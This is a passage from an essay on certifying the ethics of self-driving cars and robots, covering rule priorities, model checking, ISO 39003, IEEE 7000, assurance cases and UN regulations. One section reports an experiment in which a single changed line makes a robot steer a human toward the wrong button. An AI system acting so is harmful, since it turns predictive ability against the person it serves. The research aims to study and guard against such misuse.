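Waiting never risks a head-on collision, so in this example the property amounts to a ban on squeezing past. The four rules satisfy it. Now suppose passengers complain about driving slowly behind cyclists, and an engineer moves rule 4 up to second place. The agent's choices change as follows.

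| Oncoming lane believed clear? | Cyclist believed to be doing 10 mph or less? | Original order | Delay rule moved to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cross the line | Cross the line |
| Yes | No | Wait | Cross the line illegally |
| No | Yes | Wait | Squeeze past |
| No | No | Wait | Squeeze past |

The model checker finds the violation and returns a counterexample in which the car is behind a slow cyclist and the agent comes to believe that a lorry is approaching. Rule 1 excludes crossing the line and the delay rule excludes waiting, so the agent squeezes past the cyclist although it could have waited safely.

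A tester who tried both versions with a slow cyclist on an empty road would see no difference. The table has only four cases, so anyone could find the fault by reading it. But an agent with 30 yes-or-no beliefs has more than a billion possible combinations, and neither a reader nor a road test could check them all.

Researchers on automated driving use a more general version of such a list, called a rulebook. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), each rule is a function that measures how badly a path violates it. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that y violates more than x does. Some pairs of rules may have no ranking. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example.

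The choice between ranking rules and weighting them has ethical consequences. In the planner's cost function described earlier, a long enough delay can outweigh extra risk to a cyclist, whereas under a strict ranking no delay can. A strict ranking protects the cyclist, but it can also produce absurd results. If the widest gap available on a narrow road is 1.49 metres, the car will stay behind the cyclist indefinitely, however long the queue.

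### The robot and the hole

A small robot experiment shows the value and limits of such a proof. Winfield and colleagues built a robot with a consequence engine, a component that simulates the result of each action open to the robot and selects the most ethical. The robot had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other small robots, standing in for people, headed for the hole. They were programmed to swerve, so the robot could save them by getting in their way. In the proposed design, each outcome would score 0 if the person or robot was safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. With one "person", the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

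Those figures came from watching the robot. To get a proof, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine in a form that the model checker AJPF could check. Because a model checker needs a finite number of states, they replaced the laboratory floor with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot could reach any square in one move. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

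AJPF proved that the robot always reached its target. It could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that if the robot believed that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, that person never fell in. The team then exported the model to PRISM, which calculates probabilities, and found that the first person never fell in, while the second did about 72% of the time.

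These results are compatible because no rule counted against the robot's first move, which it made before anyone was in danger. That move was always to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second person. As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the engine considers one action at a time and cannot detect that a harmless action now may leave it with only bad ones later. Likewise, a proof about the car's choice once the woman had stepped out from between the vans would not cover its earlier choice of speed. An engineer who thought of that problem could write and verify a separate requirement about speed.

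The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, and a collision for either. AJPF checked all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine selected an action predicted to put the person in the hole only if every other action was predicted to do so too. This result is probably more useful for certification because it doesn't depend on a toy world. It holds for any surroundings that supply predictions of this form, whether or not the predictions are accurate.

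The engine's ethics were crude. It put people before robots whatever the outcome, so it could not let a robot avoid destruction by coming slightly too close to someone. It also could not treat the same outcome as worse in one context than in another. Dennis and colleagues, who built the prototype in less than a week, acknowledge both limits.

### Which layers suit a proof

Nobody proposes to prove everything about a car this way. The certification framework that Fisher and colleagues published in 2020 divides an autonomous system into three layers, and a certifier can expect different evidence for each.

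The reactions layer handles low-level control, such as keeping in lane and holding a speed. These tasks involve continuous physical quantities, which a model checker can usually handle only in coarsely simplified form. Engineers therefore rely largely on testing, along with mathematical proofs that a controller is stable. A certifier can establish that the car carries out commands accurately within stated limits.

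The rules layer contains explicit rules for normal situations, including traffic law. These rules are already symbolic, so model checking suits the layer well, and a certifier can establish that the agent follows a given set of rules. The framework cites a precedent in aviation, where researchers have formally verified the decision-making agent of an unmanned aircraft against part of the Rules of the Air.

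The principles layer takes over when the rules don't cover a situation or when following them would do harm. A certifier can check the agent's code with a tool such as AJPF to establish that the agent respects a stated order of priorities. Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer, and they describe even the formal methods for it as early ideas. For self-driving cars, they regard existing techniques and regulations as sufficient for the software in the two lower layers, but suitable requirements for the principles layer did not yet exist.

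They give two examples of what such requirements might look like. If the perceived risk of a collision is low, the car continues at the highest admissible speed. If the risk is high, or the car has little confidence in its perceptions, it slows down. The first seems doubtful, because an agent could obey it and still pass the parked vans at 50 km/h, unless its risk estimate allowed for hidden pedestrians.

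The 2020 framework is also more flexible than the position Fisher took at York. It recommends verifying the rules of systems that reason explicitly about ethics. For other systems, it recommends testing in scenarios that pose ethical problems, which is close to what Hodsdon wanted.

### What the agent believes

All these proofs concern what the agent chooses given its beliefs. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building ethical constraints into AI, carefully describes an earlier result by Dennis and others as showing that the agent selects the most ethical plan available "according to a specified policy". The proofs do not establish that the beliefs are true or that the policy is a good one.

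Suppose low sun hides an approaching motorcyclist from the cameras, and the perception software reports that the oncoming lane is clear. The agent crosses the line to pass the cyclist and hits the motorcyclist. The agent obeyed all four rules according to its own beliefs, and the proof remains valid. An error in the cyclist's reported speed, or in the software that works out how much room each option leaves, could have the same effect. In the design Charisi and colleagues describe, the agent even relies on something outside itself to determine which options violate which principles.

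Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, set this problem aside by assuming that the sensor readings are correct. They wrote the British Highway Code's rules for junctions in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into the logic programming language Prolog. Simulated cars on three roads with two junctions then consulted the rules before acting, and monitoring programs recorded violations. The assumption about sensors is reasonable for studying the rules, but a certifier can't make it about a car.

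*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by Fisher, Collins and colleagues, says that nobody can model the real world accurately in a finite way, so a model checker cannot explore everything that might happen there. The paper suggests using simplified models, extensive testing and monitoring while the system runs. It adds that certification never guarantees safety, only that a system is legally "safe enough". On this view, the proof is one piece of evidence among several, and it rules out failures in which the car had the right information but made the wrong choice.

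### Who writes the rules

According to Goldsworthy's notes in *Responsible Autonomy*, Fisher said in a 2017 talk at Lancaster University, "I don't care who writes the rules", as long as somebody writes rules that others can verify. This division of labour is reasonable for a computer scientist, but it leaves much of a regulator's hard work undone, because a model checker will prove that a system obeys a bad rule as readily as a good one. Fisher and colleagues call model checking "garbage-in, garbage-out". Some researchers check the content of the rules separately by comparing the machine's choices with an ethicist's, which *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes as an ethical Turing test.

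Traffic law is difficult to turn into logic. Sartor and colleagues found that the Highway Code's legal duties, which it marks with the word "MUST", differ from its advice about good driving, which uses phrases such as "take extra care". People know roughly what extra care involves at a junction, but a program needs additional rules that define it. Whoever writes those rules is making ethical decisions about how much care is enough.

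Even a clear prohibition leaves much unstated. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into Prolog. One rule says that a driver on a road with a solid white line must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking. The formal version has to add that the line separates two lanes and that traffic in the other lane travels in the opposite direction. It must also forbid only overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, not all overtaking.

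OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly when prompted to work through the meaning, the scene and the logic in stages. Two simpler methods got 12 and 11 right. Newer models would probably do better, but any error that survives review becomes part of the standard the checker uses to judge the car. The German rule, as Zin and colleagues translate it, has no exception for slow cyclists, so an agent that satisfied a British authority would need a different third rule and a new proof in Germany.

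The order of the rules may also have to change from street to street. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, sorts rules into groups that include safety, compliance with the road layout, predictability to others and passenger comfort. It presents its rankings of these groups only as reference points, because different driving contexts call for different priorities. An authority would therefore have to approve several rankings and the rules for switching between them, and the switching would also need to be verified.

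Research on actual road vehicles is moving in this direction. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites work towards a digital highway code and a 2024 study by König and colleagues that applied model checking to a car's behaviour planner during development. Fixing a fault found while engineers are still writing the planner costs far less than a recall.

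### Changing one line of code

An explicit ethical component is easy to corrupt for much the same reason that it is easy to inspect. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human choosing between two buttons on the floor, and the other, the assistant, knew which button was correct.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where both robots would end up and gave each of them a score, which was higher the further that robot finished from the wrong button. A single line of code then set the overall value, q, of each action:

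- ethical: q = the human's score
- competitive: q = the assistant's own score
- aggressive: q = minus the human's score

With the first version, the assistant pointed out the correct button whenever the human headed for the wrong one. With the second, it went to the correct button itself and ignored the human. With the third, it steered the human away from the correct button, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one. The rest of the code was identical. Because the assistant could predict what would help her, it could also harm her effectively. A car's planner could be changed in the same way. If somebody set the weight on risk to people outside the car to zero, the planner would ignore that risk, and a negative weight would reward endangering those people.

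Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical defence in which a robot checks its ethical rules against a secure server and shuts down if they don't match. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires regulation and legislation, with responsibility always resting on people. In a 2016 post on the experiment, Winfield still argued that "we should build ethical robots", rejecting the suggestion that nobody should.

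Supporters of verification can add that a model checker is good at finding this sort of change. Given the requirement that the assistant never points to the wrong button, the checker would reject the aggressive version and show why. Someone could also tamper with a learned planner by retraining it, and an inspector would have no single line of code to look for. But the proof applies only to the code the checker examined. A manufacturer could submit one version and install another, or alter the order of the rules in a routine update, so the authority would also have to confirm that the cars run the version that was verified.

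## The case for certifying how the developer works

Fisher was content to let others write the rules. Some specialists think a certifier should examine how the rules are written, including who decided how much room a cyclist gets, what they considered, and who was able to object. In their view, nobody can certify a component as ethical or establish ethical behaviour from a test result, but an auditor can read the records of a developer's deliberations.

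At the York workshop, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, preferred a standard that offers a method for ethical impact assessment, in which people weigh values against each other, to one that claims the values are technically present in the system. The earlier example of the overtaking gap suggests why. The planner contains only a distance, and whether that distance is fair to cyclists is a judgement about who gets hurt. The people who chose the distance either made that judgement or neglected to.

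The organisers had already described the kitemark in terms of the developers' effort. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Ethical Principles to the Ethically-Informed Engineering of Autonomous Systems*, participants discussed a mark for systems built by "teams who have done their best to consider ethical impact".

An audit might also fill a gap in existing tests. Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, a report for the European Commission's research centre, found that the new test procedures for automated driving had no scenarios for assessing fairness or transparency. They also note that passengers and people outside the vehicle sometimes have conflicting interests, which call for compromise. If fairness on the road is partly a compromise, it makes sense to ask who took part in reaching it.

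### ISO 39003 and the outcomes it leaves out

ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)*, deals with the subject more directly than any other standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in July 2023, and this first edition is still current.

The standard applies only to vehicles at level 5 on the engineering society SAE's scale of driving automation, which can drive themselves anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage. A robotaxi that serves one city is at level 4, so the standard does not cover it. Fernández Llorca and Gómez think that even a level 5 vehicle will always have some limits on where it can operate. If they are right, the standard may strictly apply to no vehicle. A robotaxi company could still use the standard's method.

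ISO also excludes "any guidance on the desired outcomes" of a vehicle's decisions. It distinguishes behaviour, which is what the developer designed and programmed, from conduct, which is what then happens on the road, and it puts conduct out of scope. It gives designers a set of considerations against which a developer can "self-certify".

The later pages don't keep to this. ISO gives example policies under which a car should not inch towards pedestrians in a way that makes them feel unsafe, and should protect human life before property when a collision is unavoidable. If the car must hit one group of people or another, it should spare the larger group where the numbers clearly differ, and otherwise try to protect whoever it detected first. It may block another vehicle to save a pedestrian, but not if that would harm its own passengers. These are desired outcomes on any ordinary reading,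 and the last one takes a side in a moral dispute.

The examples are also inconsistent. One policy has the car limit harm to other road users even if that means breaking traffic law, while the maxim given as its basis rules out illegal acts. An auditor judging a car that crossed a solid line to shield a child could find support for either verdict. It is probably very hard to write an ethics standard for driving that takes no position on how the car should drive, and it would have been better to state those positions openly and argue for them.

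The guidance on assessment is more useful. ISO suggests looking at four areas: the company's board and general policies, the team that designs the driving, the design decisions themselves, and the checks after implementation. Assessors should state in advance which ethical framework they are using, which may differ from the developer's. They may work for the developer if the report explains how independent they are. But an assessment can cover just one of the four areas, and ISO recommends that the "overall tone is one of encouragement". A certificate on this basis would attest that the developer considered certain ethical questions during design and kept control of how it dealt with them, not that the car treats anybody well. ISO does, however, describe the document as a framework for developing a future standard.

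### BS 8611, IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd

BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), or BS 8611, replaced an edition from 2016 and covers robots in general. As in ordinary safety engineering, the developer identifies hazards, assesses the risk from each, reduces it and checks the result, but BSI includes psychological and social harm as well as physical harm. A car that passes cyclists at a distance of 60 centimetres without touching them adds nothing to the injury figures, but it may frighten people into giving up cycling. Under BS 8611, a developer would treat this as a harm to design out. However, the standard is a guide, so it offers advice where a certifier would want requirements, and its listed examples are industrial, personal care, service and medical robots.

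The engineers' professional body IEEE (2021) set out a more systematic method in IEEE 7000, which is still active and which ISO (2022) has since adopted as an international standard. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists four main processes. The organisation describes how and where people will use the system, elicits and ranks the values at stake, turns those values into requirements, and designs the system to reduce the risk of breaching them. A fifth process keeps the other four transparent. The important feature is that an outsider should be able to trace a value such as fairness through to a particular design choice. A certificate would attest that the organisation did this work, using values it had largely chosen itself.

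IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, for AI systems of any kind. Its brochure *AI Ethics Certification* describes the steps. An assessor and the company agree on what the product is and which values it affects, and the assessor draws up a list of criteria based on that. The company gathers evidence on each criterion and submits a "Case for Ethics". A separate certifier then reviews the case and grants or withholds the certification mark. The Case for Ethics is similar in spirit to the ethics assurance arguments that Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*.

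The criteria fall under transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Risk to cyclists fits none of these well, though algorithmic bias, which IEEE explains as "preventing unfair or harmful outputs", is the closest. The best-known certificate went to the City of Vienna, where the first trial was of a system that sorts customer requests. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* reported that the company Digicust received another in 2024, after a process that took about a year. No maker of road vehicles appears to have announced one.

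It is also unclear whether the mark covers the developer's process or the product. One IEEE page says the programme assesses "the ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is part of the process. Another invites companies to prove that their products are "trustworthy, transparent, and responsibly designed", and "trustworthy" is a claim about the product. The York participants found the same confusion in the idea of a kitemark.

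### One requirement, from meeting room to audit

Suppose a company plans to run robotaxis in a city with many cyclists and commits to not shifting risk onto them. The steps in this example follow IEEE 7000 and ISO 39003.

The team first describes where the cars will drive and whom they will affect. It then invites passengers, a cycling charity, parents who carry children on cargo bikes, a bus operator and the city's road safety officer to discuss what matters to them. IEEE 7000 draws on three ethical theories for this stage, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021). The team uses utilitarianism to ask how many people would be injured at each overtaking gap, virtue ethics to ask how a considerate driver would overtake, and duty ethics to ask what the company owes to cyclists who never agreed to the risk. The cyclists report that a silent car passing at one metre is terrifying,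 and the passengers say they would rather not spend ten minutes behind a bicycle.

A company that relied on ISO 39003 alone might not have invited the cyclists. The standard's four categories of interested parties are producers; distributors and sellers; purchasers and operators; and government agencies together with unspecified others. It describes cyclists and pedestrians as people to whom manufacturers have a responsibility. It lists a workshop with affected parties among the activities that support the assessor's report, but the company may already have built the car by then.

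Next, an engineer drafts a rule that the car should pass the cyclist at one metre if waiting would delay the passengers by more than 20 seconds. ISO recommends eight checks for such rules, several of them adapted from Kant. One is whether the rule exploits other people's predictable behaviour. This rule does, because passing at one metre is safe only if the cyclist keeps a straight line. Another is whether the driver would still accept the rule in the place of the people it affects, and few engineers would accept this one if they were the cyclist. ISO also advises that a car stay in its lane when it is unclear whether to overtake, even if the journey takes longer. The team therefore decides that the car must either leave 1.5 metres or wait. It records its reasons, the delay to passengers and the name of the engineer who disagreed.

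Finally, the team identifies what could make the rule fail. The detector might mismeasure the width of a cargo bike, or a later update might reduce the gap. The team assigns each risk a test and a person responsible for it. An auditor would find records like these a year later.

| Record | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Minutes of the meeting with cyclists | Whether the meeting came before the team fixed the gap, and whether anyone answered the objections |
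| Requirement to leave 1.5 metres or wait | Whether the planner's settings contain the same figure |
| Results of overtaking tests | Whether the tests included a cargo bike, and what the team did about failures |
| Request to cut the gap to 1.2 metres in an update | Who approved it, on what grounds, and whether an ethics specialist could have refused |

The last row may be the most valuable. A car that leaves cyclists 1.2 metres might look acceptable on a test track, and it would pass a model checker if someone had changed the requirement to match. Only the records would show that the company had promised them more room and then reduced it because passengers complained. The auditor can also interview staff. ISO suggests examining how much discretion individual programmers had over ethical decisions, and whether the people checking the product had the authority to demand changes before release.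 These questions have factual answers, but a company could write favourable minutes afterwards, so the auditor should compare the minutes with the dated history of the software.

The auditor cannot learn from any of this whether 1.5 metres is enough, or whether the cars on the road really leave it.

### Good procedure, bad car

A developer can therefore do everything properly and still put a harmful vehicle on the road. Suppose the perception software measures the distance to the cyclist's body and overlooks a wide trailer, so that the true gap is 30 centimetres less than the car calculates. The developer's minutes, signatures and tests would all be in order, and the certificate would stay valid until somebody got hurt. Consultation doesn't guarantee a good decision either, because the developer may favour passengers, who are its paying customers, over cyclists. Conversely, a careless start-up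 might happen to ship a car that gives every cyclist two metres. Evidence about process is indirect evidence about driving, and its value depends on how often good procedures lead to considerate driving, which nobody seems to have measured.

Critics also worry about "ethics washing", in which a company uses visible ethical activity to gain a reputation its products don't deserve. IEEE's marketing gives some grounds for this worry. The first benefit listed in its brochure is that certification helps a company "project an image of responsibility", and the second is reduced liability. IEEE also offers a cheaper logo, "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd", for basic reviews that it says do not meet the requirements for certification. A taxi passenger probably wouldn't know the difference between this logo and the one for certification. The company under review pays $499 a year for a place in the register,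 and IEEE advertises the result as proof of "company dedication to ethical AI".

None of this is evidence that any certified company behaves badly. Certifiers have to advertise, the full mark requires review by a second person, and manufacturers also pay the technical services that test ordinary cars. But a brake test produces a stopping distance, which is hard to dispute, whereas an assessor who thinks a consultation was superficial has only their own judgement to defend against a paying client. Self-certification under ISO 39003 does not require even an outside assessor.

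John McDermid, a computer scientist at York who specialises in safety, pointed out at the workshop that aviation examines both the organisation and the product. This answers much of the objection. In Europe, a company that wants to certify a new airliner must first show that it is competent to design one, and the airliner must then pass its own tests. A flight test can expose a mistake that got through despite good procedures, while an audit of the company gives some reason to trust the design in conditions the flight tests didn't cover. For car safety, the UN's new rules similarly combine tests with audits of the manufacturer's safety management system.

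The two checks have to be independent for this to work. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the American regulator had delegated part of its examination of the aircraft to Boeing's own staff, so failings inside the company weakened both checks. An authority that had audited the robotaxi company would still need to measure the gap itself. The audit would help it decide where to start. If the authority learned from the records that nobody had thought about trailers, its first test should include one.

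## The case for a structured argument that joins both kinds of evidence

An authority that has measured a robotaxi's overtaking gap and read the developer's minutes still has to judge the two kinds of evidence together. Many safety engineers would put all the evidence into an assurance case, a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Each claim in the argument is supported by evidence or by smaller claims. Two teams with members at the University of York have adapted the method to ethics. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles, and these rules rely heavily on safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety.

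### How an assurance case works

Safety cases spread partly because of disasters. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry under Lord Cullen led Britain's offshore industry to adopt them. Porter and colleagues give complexity as another reason. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires a safety case because cars now contain so many electronics from so many suppliers. Regulators in defence, aviation and healthcare often want one before they approve a system.

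The writer starts with a top claim, such as "this robotaxi is acceptably safe in central Leeds". The writer then states the context, which specifies the vehicle, the streets, the weather and how much risk counts as acceptable, and a strategy for dividing the claim, such as taking one hazard at a time. The writer keeps dividing each sub-claim, such as "the car detects pedestrians at night", until a test report, a proof or an audit can support it directly. Engineers often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument.

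An assurance case is weaker than a mathematical proof because its reasons are defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn them. For example, night-time tests would give less support to the claim about pedestrians if someone noticed that all the dummies wore pale coats. A careful writer looks for such objections, called defeaters, and answers each with more evidence, a change to the vehicle or a narrower claim. Any doubt that remains should stay in the document where the authority can see it.

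### Menon and Alexander's risk profiles

British law requires the risk from a system to be as low as reasonably practicable. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, note that several designs for the same vehicle can all meet this standard and still divide the remaining risk differently. A more sensitive object detector, for instance, misses fewer people but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which makes a collision from behind more likely. In another of their examples, an autonomous vehicle travels between a small car and a lorry. It can keep closer to the car, which is safer for its own passengers if the two collide, or closer to the lorry, which is safer for everyone else. Developers have always made choices like these but had nowhere to record the ethical reasons.

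Menon and Alexander's remedy is the risk profile, an explicit account of how a design trades one risk against another. Two profiles from earlier work show how the choice can affect who gets hurt. Under "fairness in improvement", the developer tries to reduce every risk by the same amount, while under "fairness in outcome" the aim is to bring every risk down to the same level. Suppose that over some distance human drivers injure 10 cyclists, 6 pedestrians and 5 car occupants, and that a developer can prevent 9 of these 21 injuries. Equal improvement prevents three in each group and leaves 7 cyclists, 3 pedestrians and 2 occupants injured. Equal outcome leaves 4 injured in each group. Both policies leave 12 people injured, and both can reasonably be called fair.

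A profile should also describe more than the size of each risk. Menon and Alexander suggest recording who is exposed, what causes the harm, and how far away and how soon the harm occurs. For example, a collision hurts somebody on the spot, whereas a robotaxi that blocks a junction may delay an ambulance several streets away. Menon and Alexander don't rank these factors, because a developer, a passenger and a pedestrian may reasonably disagree about which of two risks of equal size is worse.

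The profile is the middle part of a longer argument, which also distinguishes the engineers' professional ethics from the ethical priorities they build into the vehicle. The template has five main claims.

| Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| The developers followed an adequate code of professional ethics | Audit records, documents from the development process |
| The vehicle's ethical priorities are adequately specified and fit the law and norms of the place where it will drive | Regulations, public consultations, earlier designs |
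| Those priorities carry through into the design | The risk profile, and design requirements that a reader can trace back to it |
| The finished vehicle meets the ethical requirements | Verification and test results |
| The developer identifies behaviour that emerges later and conflicts with the priorities, and reduces it as far as reasonably practicable | Analysis of how the surroundings, or the vehicle's learned behaviour, may change |

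Menon and Alexander set out seven phases for filling in the template, starting with the developers' own ethics and ending with the vehicle's withdrawal from service. Serious concerns in the first phase can stop the project. If testing shows that the car breaches an ethical requirement, the team goes back to the requirements. If the breach appears only on the road, the team goes back further and asks again what people expect of such a vehicle in that setting, since norms differ between a motorway and a street outside a school.

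The framework assumes compliance with human rights law but otherwise leaves the choice of ethical principles to the developer, so it handles trade-offs through disclosure. Menon and Alexander argue that if a developer has put the safety of passengers ahead of pedestrians, it should tell both groups, because people can't give informed consent to a risk they don't know about. But the process has no step at which pedestrians accept or refuse the risk. A pedestrian who objects can do little more than avoid the streets where the cars drive. Menon and Alexander acknowledge that nobody explicitly consented to the risk from human drivers either. In practice, the developer would make the trade-off, and an authority would accept or reject it on the public's behalf.

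### Porter and colleagues' four principles

Porter, Habli, McDermid and Kaas build the ethical content into the template, whose top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it". The test comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. An objection to a robotaxi service is reasonable only if it could come from someone seeking terms that others with the same aim could also accept.

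Four principles from medical ethics support the claim: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute all of this justly. A fifth, transparency, lets people check the other four. In the team's example, a robotaxi service takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. Those who stand to gain or lose include the passengers, pedestrians and local residents, the workers who build and run the service, the developer, the operator and the city council. Human taxi drivers are among those at risk.

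The developer draws up three tables. The first lists each group's benefits, with evidence of how likely and how important each one is. The second does the same for hazards, which include anxiety, loss of privacy and biased detection as well as collisions. The third covers autonomy, which here includes manipulation, deception, informed consent and whether people can stop the vehicle if it malfunctions. It also covers whether the vehicle takes into account the things that people affected by it would want it to. For example, a lone passenger at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunken stag party.

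For the justice argument, the developer then compares the tables across groups. No group may bear risk without any benefit, and a group that gains very little must get more or receive other compensation. The developer must also check whether the service entrenches existing inequalities, for example because disabled people can't use it or because poorer residents have to go further for affordable transport. Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, discuss the remaining problems. They repeatedly compare their intuitions with ethical principles and with technical, legal and financial facts, and adjust the plan until nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise. John Rawls, who used a similar procedure to work out principles of justice, called the end point reflective equilibrium. Agreement on the robotaxis might depend on the council publishing air-quality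 figures or on retraining for the taxi drivers.

Porter and colleagues say who must accept the result, and they give cyclists, residents and taxi drivers much more power than Menon and Alexander do. It is doubtful whether this could work in a real city. The pattern has no rule for breaking a deadlock, such as when cyclists refuse a service that wheelchair users badly want. Porter and colleagues recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the richest and loudest participants from dominating. How well this works would depend largely on who appoints and pays that person.

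The pattern also appears to conflict with the European Commission's expert group on what counts as compensation. Porter and colleagues include cleaner air among the benefits to residents and pedestrians, and they let other benefits compensate a group whose safety barely improves. A service that slightly increased the danger to pedestrians while greatly improving their air might be accepted in the discussion that Porter and colleagues describe, but it would fail the European test, which doesn't count cleaner air as compensation.

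The team acknowledges that many of the measures it needs don't exist yet. Nobody has settled how to measure anxiety or a loss of autonomy, or how much of either is tolerable. It is also unclear which groups to count as affected. They could include the miners who supply minerals for the sensors and the people who label the training images, and leaving them out for convenience may hide serious harm.

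### A fragment for a robotaxi

A small example makes the two abstract templates easier to follow. The top claim is that no group of road users bears undue risk from a robotaxi service. The context specifies a city with many cyclists, speeds up to 50 km/h and no driving in snow. It also defines "undue" as more risk per kilometre than human-driven traffic poses to the same group. The strategy is to consider each group separately. The branch for cyclists might look like this.

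| Sub-claim | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the gap after hearing from cyclists | Dated minutes, and the requirement to leave 1.5 metres or wait | Process |
| The perception software locates cyclists accurately | Measured errors on labelled images and sensor recordings, by type of bicycle | Component-level |
| The planner never chooses a smaller gap if waiting is safe | A model checker's proof, or a review of the planner's settings and logs | Component-level |
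| The car leaves 1.5 metres in practice | Passes measured from outside the car, on a track and in traffic | Output-based |
| Cyclists suffer no more injuries per kilometre than they do from human drivers | A forecast before launch, then crash records | Output-based |
| No software update narrows the gap unnoticed | Approval records for updates, and a repeat of the overtaking tests after each one | Process and output-based |

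A reviewer raises the earlier example, in which the perception software overlooked a wide bicycle trailer. The planner logs a gap of 1.5 metres when the true gap is 1.2, yet the proof about the planner still holds and the vehicle passes tests with ordinary bicycles. The fault appears only when someone tests the vehicle with a trailer and compares the tape-measured gap with the logged one.

The developer can answer the objection by retraining the software, making the cars leave more room around any bicycle whose outline is uncertain, or keeping them off routes where trailers are common. The assurance case records the objection, the test and the remedy, so the person who assesses next year's version knows to repeat the test.

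Knowing how the car locates a bicycle gives the authority reason to expect good behaviour around bicycles that nobody tested, and measuring the gap from outside shows whether that expectation was right. Neither is evidence about next month's software, so for that the authority has to rely on the approval records and the repeated tests. A certifier with only one kind of evidence could have missed the trailer fault, or found it once and not noticed when an update brought it back.

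The evidence doesn't determine what "undue" means, however. Suppose the robotaxis injure cyclists at the same rate as human drivers do and halve the injuries to everybody else. The claim succeeds under the definition in the context, but someone who believes in fairness in outcome would say it fails, without disputing any test result. That definition contains the most important moral decision in the fragment, and a busy reviewer could easily skip it, so an authority would do well to read it first.

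### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted on two regulations whose technical requirements are meant to match. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a 1998 treaty, including countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 treaty on type approval. According to the session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia, Britain and the United States. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

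The global regulation has been on the UN's register since that day, but it doesn't bind manufacturers by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must notify the forum if it can't. Regulation 185 is still a draft and can't take effect until the objection period opened by the United Nations notice ends, around 30 January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the new rules would enter into force in about a month.

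Both texts approach approval differently from the European regulation described earlier, which sets a formula for the minimum time to collision. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to the reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This is attractive for an ethical requirement because no regulator has to fix one overtaking gap for every street in the world, and a manufacturer can explain why its choice suits narrow lanes in Porto or wide ones in Phoenix. But two authorities may read the same explanation and reach opposite verdicts.

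The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of organised procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk over the life of the ADS. This system must be audited, and the audit criteria depend partly on a guidance document that is still in draft. Proposed wording on GlobalAutoRegs would have the authority verify that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of its work, and gives evidence of commitment to safety. Some of the other edits point towards a lighter check. One would replace a sentence about "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. Another would replace the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a reference to the existence and maintenance of training plans. Confirming that a training plan exists takes an auditor less time than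 finding out whether anyone learned from it.

Next, the manufacturer must show that its test environments are credible. A million simulated passes are weak evidence if the simulated cyclists never wobble, or if the simulated cameras show them more clearly than real cameras would in the rain. The manufacturer can check the simulator by running the same manoeuvre on a track and comparing the results, though a good match on dry asphalt is little evidence of a good match on wet cobbles. It also needs evidence from track tests and trials on public roads.

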